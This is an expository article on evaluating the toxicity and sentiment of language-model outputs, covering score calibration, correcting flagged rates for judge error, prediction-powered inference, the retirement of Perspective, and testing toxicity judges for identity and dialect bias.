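Many papers interpret a toxicity score as the share of people who would find a text toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a Perspective score of 0.7 to mean 7 out of 10 people. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes 0.8 to mean around 80% of users, and *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains 0.6 as 6 out of 10 raters. This interpretation apparently comes from Perspective's documentation. A GitHub user quoted a passage in which the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic".

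*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) argues that Jigsaw's calibration method allows researchers to read a score as a probability of toxicity, and *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) relies on that argument. Hartmann and colleagues disagree. They write that the scores don't correspond to annotator agreement, severity or how common toxicity is, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless.

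Both accounts of the procedure can be true, because a score can be calibrated for one collection of texts and wrong for another. Suppose a judge trained on a balanced dataset gives a text a score of 0.7, and this is the correct probability that the text is toxic when half the collection is. Correcting the odds for a generator's rate of toxic text lowers that probability to 0.21 if 10% of its texts are toxic, and to below 0.05 if 2% are.

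A well-calibrated score of 0.7 means that about 70% of texts with that score are toxic, but not necessarily that 70% of readers would call each one toxic. For example, ten texts might score 0.7, with every reader finding the same seven toxic and the other three harmless. To estimate the share of readers, a developer can train the classifier head on the fraction of raters who chose "toxic", since the cross-entropy loss also accepts fractional labels such as 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues recommend this kind of score for any successor to Perspective.

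Tests on real comments support the sceptics. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had five people label 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 election. Only about 20% of the tweets that Perspective scored at about 0.7 were toxic by majority vote. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Their raters considered 19% of comments toxic when Perspective scored them 0.5 to 0.6, 37% at 0.8 to 0.9, and only about half at 0.9 or more. Their sample favoured comments that people disagree about and left out most of the worst abuse, so the percentages at high scores are probably lower than they would be for ordinary comments.

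### Testing and repairing calibration

To test calibration, a researcher sorts texts into bands by score, has people label a sample from each band, and compares the band's average score with the share labeled toxic. Vidgen and colleagues took 50 tweets from each of 20 bands.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the score and y is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, so lower is better. On tweets that Vidgen and colleagues had held out, recalibration cut it from 0.25 to 0.06. The improvement mainly shows how inflated the raw scores were. Toxic tweets were rare in the sample (the annotators each marked between 12 and 103 of the 1,000), so giving every tweet a score of 0.05 would probably also have produced a Brier score below 0.1.

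Platt scaling repairs calibration by fitting a curve with two parameters, a and c:

new score = σ(a·z + c), with z = ln(p / (1 − p))

For an embedding judge, z is the head's sum w·e + b. Changing a stretches or compresses the scores, and changing c shifts them up or down. The odds correction is the special case where a is 1. With a toxic share of 10%, c is ln(1/9), or −2.2, and a score of 0.7 becomes 0.21 as before.

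Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, and requires only that the new score never falls as the old one rises. Suppose five texts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and people label them 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means toxic. The second label is higher than the third, so the method merges those two texts and gives both their average label, 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth label, 0, so it merges that text too and gives all three their average, 0.33. The new scores are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 1.

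The top text now has a probability of 1 based on a single label. ZeroEntropy's *Isotonic Regression* warns that the method needs more labels than Platt scaling and can overfit at the ends of the range. With a few hundred labels, Platt scaling is the safer choice. Vidgen and colleagues found that the precision of their smooth-curve method improved more slowly as they approached 1,000 labels.

Platt scaling leaves the order of the texts unchanged when a is positive, and isotonic regression can only add ties. So neither method helps a judge whose scores don't separate toxic texts from harmless ones. Vidgen and colleagues also recalibrated an academic hate speech classifier, and its corrected probability never rose above 0.4, so it would have flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

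### From many scores to one number

The usual summary statistics can rank the same generators differently. In this invented example, generator A occasionally writes something vicious, while every text from generator B is slightly questionable.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 100 outputs | 95 at 0.02, five at 0.90 | All at 0.10 |
| Mean score | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| Share above 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
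| Expected highest score in 25 outputs | 0.66 | 0.10 |

B is worse by the mean, but A is worse by the other two measures. If the scores are calibrated, the mean is the best estimate of the share of texts that are toxic, because 100 texts scored 0.10 should include about ten toxic ones. If they aren't, B's mean may only show that the judge never scores this kind of harmless text near zero.

The share of texts that score above a threshold is easier to explain, but it depends on the threshold. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates in the election study, received two tweets with a Perspective score above 0.8 and ten above 0.7. Researchers have no standard threshold. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, Vidgen and colleagues describe 0.8 as Perspective's recommendation, and someone on GitHub suggested 0.7 as a starting point for Detoxify. A researcher should fix the threshold before comparing generators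 and also show the result at one or two others, because the claim is weak if the ranking changes.

Some studies also combine several attributes. Corbo and colleagues summarise six Perspective scores, such as insult and threat, by their average or maximum. A text with 0.9 for threat and 0.1 for the other five averages only 0.23, so the average can hide a serious threat.

The usual summary for sentiment is the success rate, the share of outputs that the judge assigns to the target sentiment. Researchers should compare it with a baseline without steering, since the generators in the DATG experiment turned more than a third of negative openings positive even when unsteered. They should also report results for positive and negative targets separately, because a generator that tends to write positive text will do well on positive targets and badly on negative ones.

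Expected maximum toxicity measures a generator's worst case. It is the highest toxicity score among the generator's continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Gehman and colleagues used 25 continuations per prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. They also reported toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2 on harmless prompts, expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 and toxicity probability was 0.48.

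GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 could arise even if far fewer than half of its texts were toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxic share of 2.6% would produce that score with 25 texts per prompt, because 1 − 0.974²⁵ is 0.48. The real share must have been higher, since some prompts are riskier than others. The worst case still matters to a company whose product writes millions of texts. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on an early Google language model, argues that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications.

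Both measures rise with the number of texts per prompt. Without any prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. This may have distorted Gehman and colleagues' comparison of PPLM, a slow steering method, with a GPT-2 that they had trained further on non-toxic text. PPLM generated only 10 texts per prompt, while the other methods generated 25. On harmless prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the further-trained GPT-2. With 25 texts, PPLM's figure could have been as high as 0.37, so its lower score may only reflect the smaller sample.

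Taking a maximum also magnifies the effect of the judge's false positives, as it does for a long text scored in pieces. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 25 harmless continuations for about 40% of prompts.

### Fluency and relevance

A generator that writes nothing, or only gibberish, can get an excellent toxicity score. FUDGE came close to this in the DATG experiment. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing platform that uses Perspective to score responses to 946 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and reports the share that pass. A model that refused every prompt would probably pass nearly all of them. The platform therefore also tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

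Perplexity catches gibberish but not repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. A text can also be fluent, harmless and irrelevant, so someone has to check that it responds to the prompt. It is better to also report the share of outputs that meet all the requirements, because separate averages don't determine it. If 80% of outputs are non-toxic and 80% are fluent and relevant, the share that are all three could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

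### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

The share of texts that a judge flags is usually not the share that people would call toxic. Let θ be the true toxic share and p the flagged share. The judge flags toxic texts at a rate equal to its sensitivity and harmless ones at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

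and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges, but the algebra is the same for any judge with yes-or-no verdicts.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of one generator's texts and 7% of another's. The corrected rates are 0.05 / 0.75 = 6.7% and 0.02 / 0.75 = 2.7%. The second generator produces toxic text 30% less often than the first by the raw rates, but 60% less often by the corrected rates. The two comparisons differ because this judge would flag 5% of texts even from a harmless generator.

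*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw rates are too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above. That point is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 20% for this judge.

A flagged rate of zero can also be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitor transaction agents, concludes that without human labels such a rate sets no limit on the true rate, because the judge may be unable to detect the fault. If labels showed a sensitivity of 0.2, zero flags in 1,000 texts would put the true rate below about 1.5%.

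### Why each generator needs its own error rates

The corrected rates of 6.7% and 2.7% are valid only if the judge has the same error rates on both generators' output. Suppose the first generator often swears in a friendly way, which lowers the judge's specificity on its output from 0.95 to 0.90. Its corrected rate is then zero, and the other generator is the more toxic one. This is a realistic risk, since Perspective did far worse on GPT-4's harmless texts than on GPT-3.5's.

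*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them much worse. An LLM judge graded the models' responses to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

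The reason is the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the other figures, and J was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A toxicity judge with a J of 0.75 is much safer, but using the same error rates for both models can also fail when J is moderate. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, J was 0.40 and 0.52, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

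Lee and colleagues defend sharing the judge's error rates across models when its mistakes depend only on whether a response is right or wrong, and not on which model wrote it. Sharing would save a lot of labelling, but a researcher can only check that the condition holds by labelling some output from every model. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the J values, with confidence intervals.

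### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

A corrected rate is uncertain because the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity all come from samples. If n is the number of scored texts, and people have labelled m₁ toxic and m₀ harmless ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Scoring more texts shrinks only the first term. When toxicity is rare, (1 − θ)² is close to 1 and θ² is tiny, so most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, and labeling additional harmless texts reduces it most.

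A bootstrap can replace the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its LLM judge had correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the papers, drew a sensitivity and specificity at random from the ranges consistent with these counts, and applied the correction.

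Researchers should resample prompts rather than individual outputs, because continuations of the same prompt tend to be similar. When two generators answer the same prompts, each resample should use the same selection of prompts for both.

### Combining a few labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. In the notation of *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, slightly simplified, the estimate is

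θ = H + λ(J_all − J_lab)

Here H is the share of a small labelled sample that people marked as toxic, J_lab is the share of that sample that the judge flagged, and J_all is the share it flagged in a much larger unlabelled sample. The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets.

Suppose people find 6% of 500 texts toxic. The judge flags 9% of those 500 and 10% of 10,000 unlabelled texts. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly fewer toxic texts than usual, so the estimate should be a little higher than 6%. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 6.5%.

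If the judge flags too many texts, it does so in both samples, and the excess cancels out on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the judge is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), make no assumptions about how the judge works. The method also accepts raw scores, so an embedding judge doesn't need a threshold.

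The original method sets λ to 1, which can be worse than ignoring the judge when the judge is inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, so λ is high for a good judge and near zero for a useless one. When λ is near zero, the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

The table compares the methods for the two generators, where the judge flagged 10% of one's texts and 7% of the other's. For each generator, it assumes 10,000 scored texts and 500 randomly chosen labelled ones, all independent. Rates are in percent and differences in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

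| Method | Flagged at 10% | Flagged at 7% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.7 ± 2.2 | 2.7 ± 1.4 | 4.0 ± 2.6 |
| Correction, separate error rates | 6.7 ± 2.9 | 2.7 ± 2.7 | 4.0 ± 3.9 |
| Correction, shared error rates | 6.7 ± 2.1 | 2.7 ± 2.0 | 4.0 ± 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned λ | 6.7 ± 1.7 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 4.0 ± 2.1 |

When error rates are estimated separately for each generator, the corrected score is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. A researcher who has labels for 500 random outputs from every generator would therefore do better to use only those labels. Sharing error rates across generators gives by far the narrowest interval for the difference between them, but that interval is invalid if the judge's error rates differ between generators.

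Tuned prediction-powered inference is the best choice here, though the gain is modest. For the first generator, it makes 500 labels as informative as about 790. With λ fixed at 1, the margin would be ± 2.2, no better than using the labels alone. A more accurate judge would reduce the labelling needed further.

The method requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the output under study. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the texts come from elsewhere, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The method also doesn't correct adequately for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

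### When the judge changes

None of these methods helps if the judge changes between two measurements. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues had scored the same prompts with Perspective before September 2020. By February 2023, about 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had moved the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in toxic prompts, although their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

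They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, climbed from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had nearly the same score, so a small change could move one a long way. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, but anyone choosing between models in the middle of the table would have been comparing scores from different versions of Perspective, even though HELM had been running for only about six months.

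Research on steering methods has the same problem, because authors often copy the results of older methods from earlier papers. UDDIA, a method only a few months old, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring the same outputs gave 23.6%. A new method with a score of 28% would have appeared to beat UDDIA despite being worse.

The prompts need rescoring as well as the outputs, because studies often report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If the prompt labels date from 2020, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the newer version scores as non-toxic, which makes the generators look safer than they would on prompts that are toxic by the new standard.

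### After Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers users no direct help moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data, and 83 as a baseline for other classifiers. The other 18 were critiques. After the closure, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective, so a new generator can't be added to an old comparison.

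Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets with Perspective between May and August 2026 to preserve what they could, and released the results for 5.9 million text snippets. The archive covers RealToxicityPrompts and data from the DATG study. It contains scores for six attributes, record identifiers and the time of each query, but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets. Perspective never published version numbers, so the query time is the closest available substitute.

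Researchers can use the archive to link a new judge to the old results by running the judge on the archived texts and finding the threshold at which it flags about the same share as Perspective did at 0.5. The match will be imperfect. On the tweets in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation service. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparisons, and using human labels or calibrated open classifiers for new evaluations.

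They also set out ten requirements for a successor. It should have fixed versions, a clear statement of what it measures, scores that reflect how much people agree, and results for every language it supports. It should take context into account and be open to audit. It should also be independent of the systems it grades, involve affected communities, undergo regular audits and have stable funding. According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier has both fixed versions and a properly defined attribute.

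An embedding judge can meet the requirement for fixed versions if the developer stores both the embedding model and the head. A judge built on a hosted embedding model, such as the Delft classifier, is as vulnerable as Perspective was. The head's weights fit only the vectors of one embedding model, so the judge stops working when the provider retires that model.

### What to record

Another researcher can repeat a result only if the study preserves the following:

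- **Generator:** the exact model version, the prompts, the decoding settings, and the number and maximum length of outputs per prompt.
- **Judge:** the embedding model's version, the pooling method, any task phrase added to the input, the head's weights and the calibration curve.
- **Input:** whether the judge saw the prompt, and where it cut off long texts. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit that its published documentation omitted.
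- **Scoring:** the date, the threshold and the reason for choosing it, and the formula for each summary.
- **Human labels:** every rater's individual label, how the researcher chose the texts, and the sensitivity and specificity for each generator with their intervals.
- **Outputs:** the generated texts themselves, with their raw scores.

The texts matter most because anyone who has them can apply a better judge later. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old outputs whenever they compare a new method with earlier ones, and to treat results without published outputs as unsafe to compare. For a benchmark that keeps growing, they recommend rescoring a fixed control set each time a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the outputs of every earlier model need rescoring too.

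## Finding bias in the judge

A toxicity judge is biased if its score depends on something other than toxicity, such as which group a text mentions or which dialect the writer uses. This can distort comparisons between generators. If the word "gay" raises the score, a generator that often writes about gay people will look more toxic than one that avoids the subject, even if everything it writes about them is friendly. A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be biased, so researchers have to test for bias separately.

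### How a classifier head learns a group's name

Training rewards a classifier head only for predicting the labels, so the head puts weight on any direction in the embedding that helps predict them, whether that direction represents hostility or just the mention of Muslims. Embeddings usually represent topic well, so the head can easily learn to use such mentions.

Online abuse often targets minorities, and the names of those groups appear disproportionately in toxic comments. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) searched HateXplain, a dataset of short posts, for neutral words for marginalised groups. They found that 85% of the sentences containing these words were labelled hateful.

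Suppose a group's name appears in 5% of toxic comments and 0.5% of harmless ones. A head that treated the name as independent evidence would multiply the odds of toxicity by ten, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to its sum z. If a harmless sentence scored 0.10, adding the name would raise its odds of toxicity from 1:9 to 10:9 and its score to 0.53. In an embedding judge, the name shifts the embedding by some vector d, which changes z by w·d.

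Dixon and colleagues described this fault in 2018 in an early Jigsaw classifier, now of historical interest. Hartmann and colleagues recount in their review of Perspective that the classifier scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. According to *SS-BERT* (2021), Dixon and colleagues attributed the fault to identity terms appearing much more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Training the encoder as well as the head doesn't necessarily help, since *SS-BERT* also describes a fine-tuned BERT classifier that relied too much on identity terms and too little on their context.

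*IndiCASA* (2025) used contrastive learning to train a small model, MiniLM, on sentences about Indian stereotypes. The model's embeddings then formed visible clusters for different identities, and a head on the frozen encoder could label sentences as stereotypical or not. Because this training was meant to bring out such differences, an off-the-shelf embedding model may separate the groups less cleanly.

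### Swapping identity terms

The most direct test is to change only the group's name in a sentence and compare the scores. In an early example, *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective gave "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17 and "You are a Tamilian!" 0.74. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, Unitary's older classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, on a sentence about a man pointing a gun at a woman. The sentence scored 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the Muslim version.

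Neutral sentences are best for testing because the logistic function flattens near 0 and 1. If a name adds 1 to z, it can raise a mild sentence's score from 0.27 to 0.50, but a vicious sentence's score only from 0.95 to 0.98. Swapping names in an insult can also change its meaning, since an insult based on a stereotype of one group may make no sense for another.

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) is the classic study for sentiment. They built 8,640 sentences by filling 11 templates with pairs such as "my son" and "my daughter", or with first names common among African Americans or European Americans. They then collected scores for these sentences from 219 systems entered in a competition on emotion in tweets.

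Of the 36 entries that predicted how positive a writer felt, 22 gave consistently higher scores to sentences about women and nine to sentences about men. The direction was more consistent for race, with 29 giving higher scores to sentences with European American names and four to sentences with African American names. The average gaps were below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest gap for a single pair of sentences across all the tasks was 0.34.

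Those systems are long out of date, but comparing them with the organisers' baseline suggests a possible source of bias in embedding judges. The baseline used only the words in the labelled tweets, and its racial gaps varied by less than 0.002 across sentence pairs, compared with up to 0.15 for the competition entries. Many of the entries also used sentence embeddings or word lists built from other text. Names such as Latisha were probably rare in the labelled tweets, so the entries may have picked up much of their racial bias from these outside resources. If so, a developer could balance the labels perfectly and still get a biased judge because of the embedding model.

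*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) repeated the test on several small language models. All of them rated sentences about women as slightly more emotionally intense, while the racial gap differed in direction between models.

Templates are much simpler than most generated text. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) tested more natural language in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*. They replaced the names in 8,891 real tweets with names common in different countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country, and ran fine-tuned classifiers from the RoBERTa family on these versions. Compared with the original tweets, versions with Moroccan names got 60% more "anger" labels, while those with British names got 3% more.

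The hate speech classifier, by contrast, labelled 23.5% more tweets hateful with British names but only 2% more with Moroccan ones. A developer who trains several heads on one embedding model therefore has to test each head, because a bias in one is weak evidence about the others.

A test that uses only one word per group could also easily miss bias, because the gap in scores depends on the word chosen. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, using 34 pairs of neutral terms. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority group's term, while the gap for the broader LGBTQ+ label was only 0.05.

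General-purpose language models can make the same mistake. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), someone writes that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged the sentence as harmful, but Gemma-2-9B didn't.

### Comparing false-positive rates

Swapping terms shows that a judge reacts to a name, but not how many mistakes this causes in practice. To measure that, researchers compare the share of harmless texts that the judge flags (its false-positive rate) for different groups mentioned in the texts. In this invented example, each column covers 1,000 texts, 200 of them toxic.

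| | No group mentioned | Gay people mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts flagged | 140 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 40 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| All texts flagged | 180 | 260 |

The judge is equally accurate on both sets because it wrongly flags 40 more harmless texts about gay people but misses 40 fewer toxic ones. Both sets are equally toxic, yet the judge flags 44% more texts in the set about gay people. With 800 harmless texts per column, the margins of error on the false-positive rates are about 1.5 and 2 percentage points, so the difference between the rates is real. With 80 per column, the margins would be about 5 and 7 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

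Real gaps can be far larger. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested Google's moderation service and Perspective on ToxiGen, a dataset of partly machine-generated statements about minorities, many of them hateful without using slurs. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones, so researchers should always check for missed toxic texts as well as false alarms.

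The same study used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to the score by hiding different combinations of words. Of the 50 words that contributed most to the Google service's false positives on ToxiGen, 26 were identity terms. In hateful texts that the services missed, cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores.

False-positive rates depend on the threshold, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) notes that this choice can drastically change the result. The paper proposes measures that need no threshold and tests them on 450,000 comments labelled for the identities they mention. Measuring AUC separately within each group can miss bias, because a judge that adds the same amount to the score of every text about Muslims still ranks those texts correctly among themselves. Comparing harmless texts about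 Muslims with toxic texts about other subjects reveals the bias, because too many of the harmless texts score higher.

Dialect can be tested in much the same way. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that markers of African-American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

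The gap persists in older classifiers that people still use. Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.279 and 0.148, and the classifier flagged more of the African-American English tweets at almost every threshold. However, Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and didn't match their content, so part of the gap may come from differences in topic or swearing. A cleaner test would compare the same sentence in both dialects, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying".

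### Functional tests: HateCheck

A judge may treat all groups alike and still misread what a text says about them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the *HateCheck* test set to find such errors. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then chose 29 functions to test. Eighteen cover forms of hate, such as threats and misspelled abuse, and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate, like "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

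Templates supply the same sentences for seven groups. Five people checked each case, and the researchers dropped templates that produced unclear cases, leaving 3,728. The table shows the percentage of harmless cases that three classifiers got right in the original study. The two BERT classifiers differ only in the tweets they were fine-tuned on.

| Harmless cases | BERT, first set of tweets | BERT, second set | Perspective, 2020 |
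|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("I live with two Muslims") | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Positive ("Immigrants are great") | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |

The large gap between the BERT classifiers on neutral mentions shows how much the training tweets matter. Both classifiers did badly on negated hate, so that failure is harder to blame on one dataset. The first classifier also missed a lot of hate against women. It was right on 35% of the template cases about them, compared with about 70% for every other group.

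These results are historical. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) reran HateCheck in spring 2025 for *Classification is a RAG problem*. OpenAI's moderation service, using only its hate categories, caught every hateful case and wrongly flagged 23 of 1,165 harmless ones. With the same attribute and threshold as in 2020, Perspective's accuracy had risen from 48% to 79% on harmless cases and fallen from 90% to 81% on hateful ones.

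HateCheck had been public for more than four years by then, so a developer could have trained a model on it. Willats and colleagues, who work for a company with a competing product, also filled the templates with three new groups: Trump voters, furries and homeless people. OpenAI's F1 fell from 0.996 to 0.923 and Perspective's from 0.851 to 0.143. The drops may partly reflect how each company defines hate, since many definitions don't cover these groups. Using all its attributes, Perspective reached 0.771.

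LLM judges can fail bias tests too. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 was wrong on 8% of neutral identity statements but on 94% of cases that quote hate to condemn it.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four newer LLMs in September 2026. Each had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, above 0.95. To look for bias, Wang and Song used 421 templates available for all seven groups and computed each group's excess error:

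excess error = average over templates of (error for the group − mean error for the other six groups)

Every group appears in the same sentence templates, so a difference in error rates must come from the group's name. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash.

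The models' explanations suggest a possible reason. Hy4 often described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but called the same sentence about another group an attack on that group. It made this kind of switch in 22 of 30 missed templates. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't eliminate the difference in error rates. A model's explanations may not describe how it reached its answers, but that difference doesn't depend on them.

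Wang and Song also found that apparent differences in false positives between groups mostly vanished when they compared identical templates. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and these hard cases had made the judges look biased against those groups. A researcher who compares groups on ordinary text can make the same mistake if one group's texts are harder to judge.

A developer has to change some of HateCheck's labels before using it on a toxicity judge. HateCheck counts "You make me sick" as harmless because the sentence attacks an individual rather than a protected group, but a toxicity judge should flag it. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses. The test cases average nine words, so they reveal little about how a judge handles a long story.

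### Other languages

A judge trained mostly on English can miss abuse in another language. In a 2021 example from Ghosh and colleagues, Perspective scored an English sentence containing an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same sentence with the word's English equivalent at 0.97. A sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian term of abuse for journalists, scored 0.18, and spelling out the term's meaning raised the score to 0.71.

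To find such words without a ready-made list, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for terms that were unusually common in tweets with high toxicity scores. They put each term into 33 template sentences and grouped the terms by how they changed the sentences' scores. They also asked people in each country how offensive the terms were. In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores, but local raters found the group containing these words no more offensive than a group that hardly affected the scores.

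An unfamiliar language can also raise scores. When Barriere and Cifuentes translated tweets into Basque and Maori, texts that the underlying language model predicted less well tended to get higher hate scores. The correlation was 0.23 in Basque and 0.22 in Maori, compared with 0.03 in English. A judge may therefore miss insults in a language it handles poorly and also flag harmless text because it is unusual.

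*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar functional tests in ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which often have no direct equivalent in other languages, so developers need native speakers to write extra cases. They also need to check the threshold separately for each language. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, which would make a model that generates German text look more toxic than it is.

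### Whose judgement the labels record

A judge trained on a balanced dataset can still learn the raters' prejudices. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its author probably spoke African-American English. Sap and colleagues also measured raters' beliefs in a 2022 study. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, raters in that study who held more racist beliefs tended to be more lenient towards anti-Black language and stricter about African-American English.

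Majority labels can erase the view of a small group. Suppose a fifth of the raters belong to the group that a comment targets, and only they recognise it as an insult. If three raters are drawn at random, the majority will label the comment toxic about 10% of the time. A head trained on many such comments will learn to classify them as harmless.

Keeping every rater's label avoids this loss. The head can learn from the share of raters who said "toxic", here about 0.2, though a threshold of 0.5 will still mark the comment as non-toxic. With a frozen embedding, a developer could also train one head on each rater group's labels and report the scores separately. A reader would then see that the targeted group finds a generator's output much more toxic than others do.

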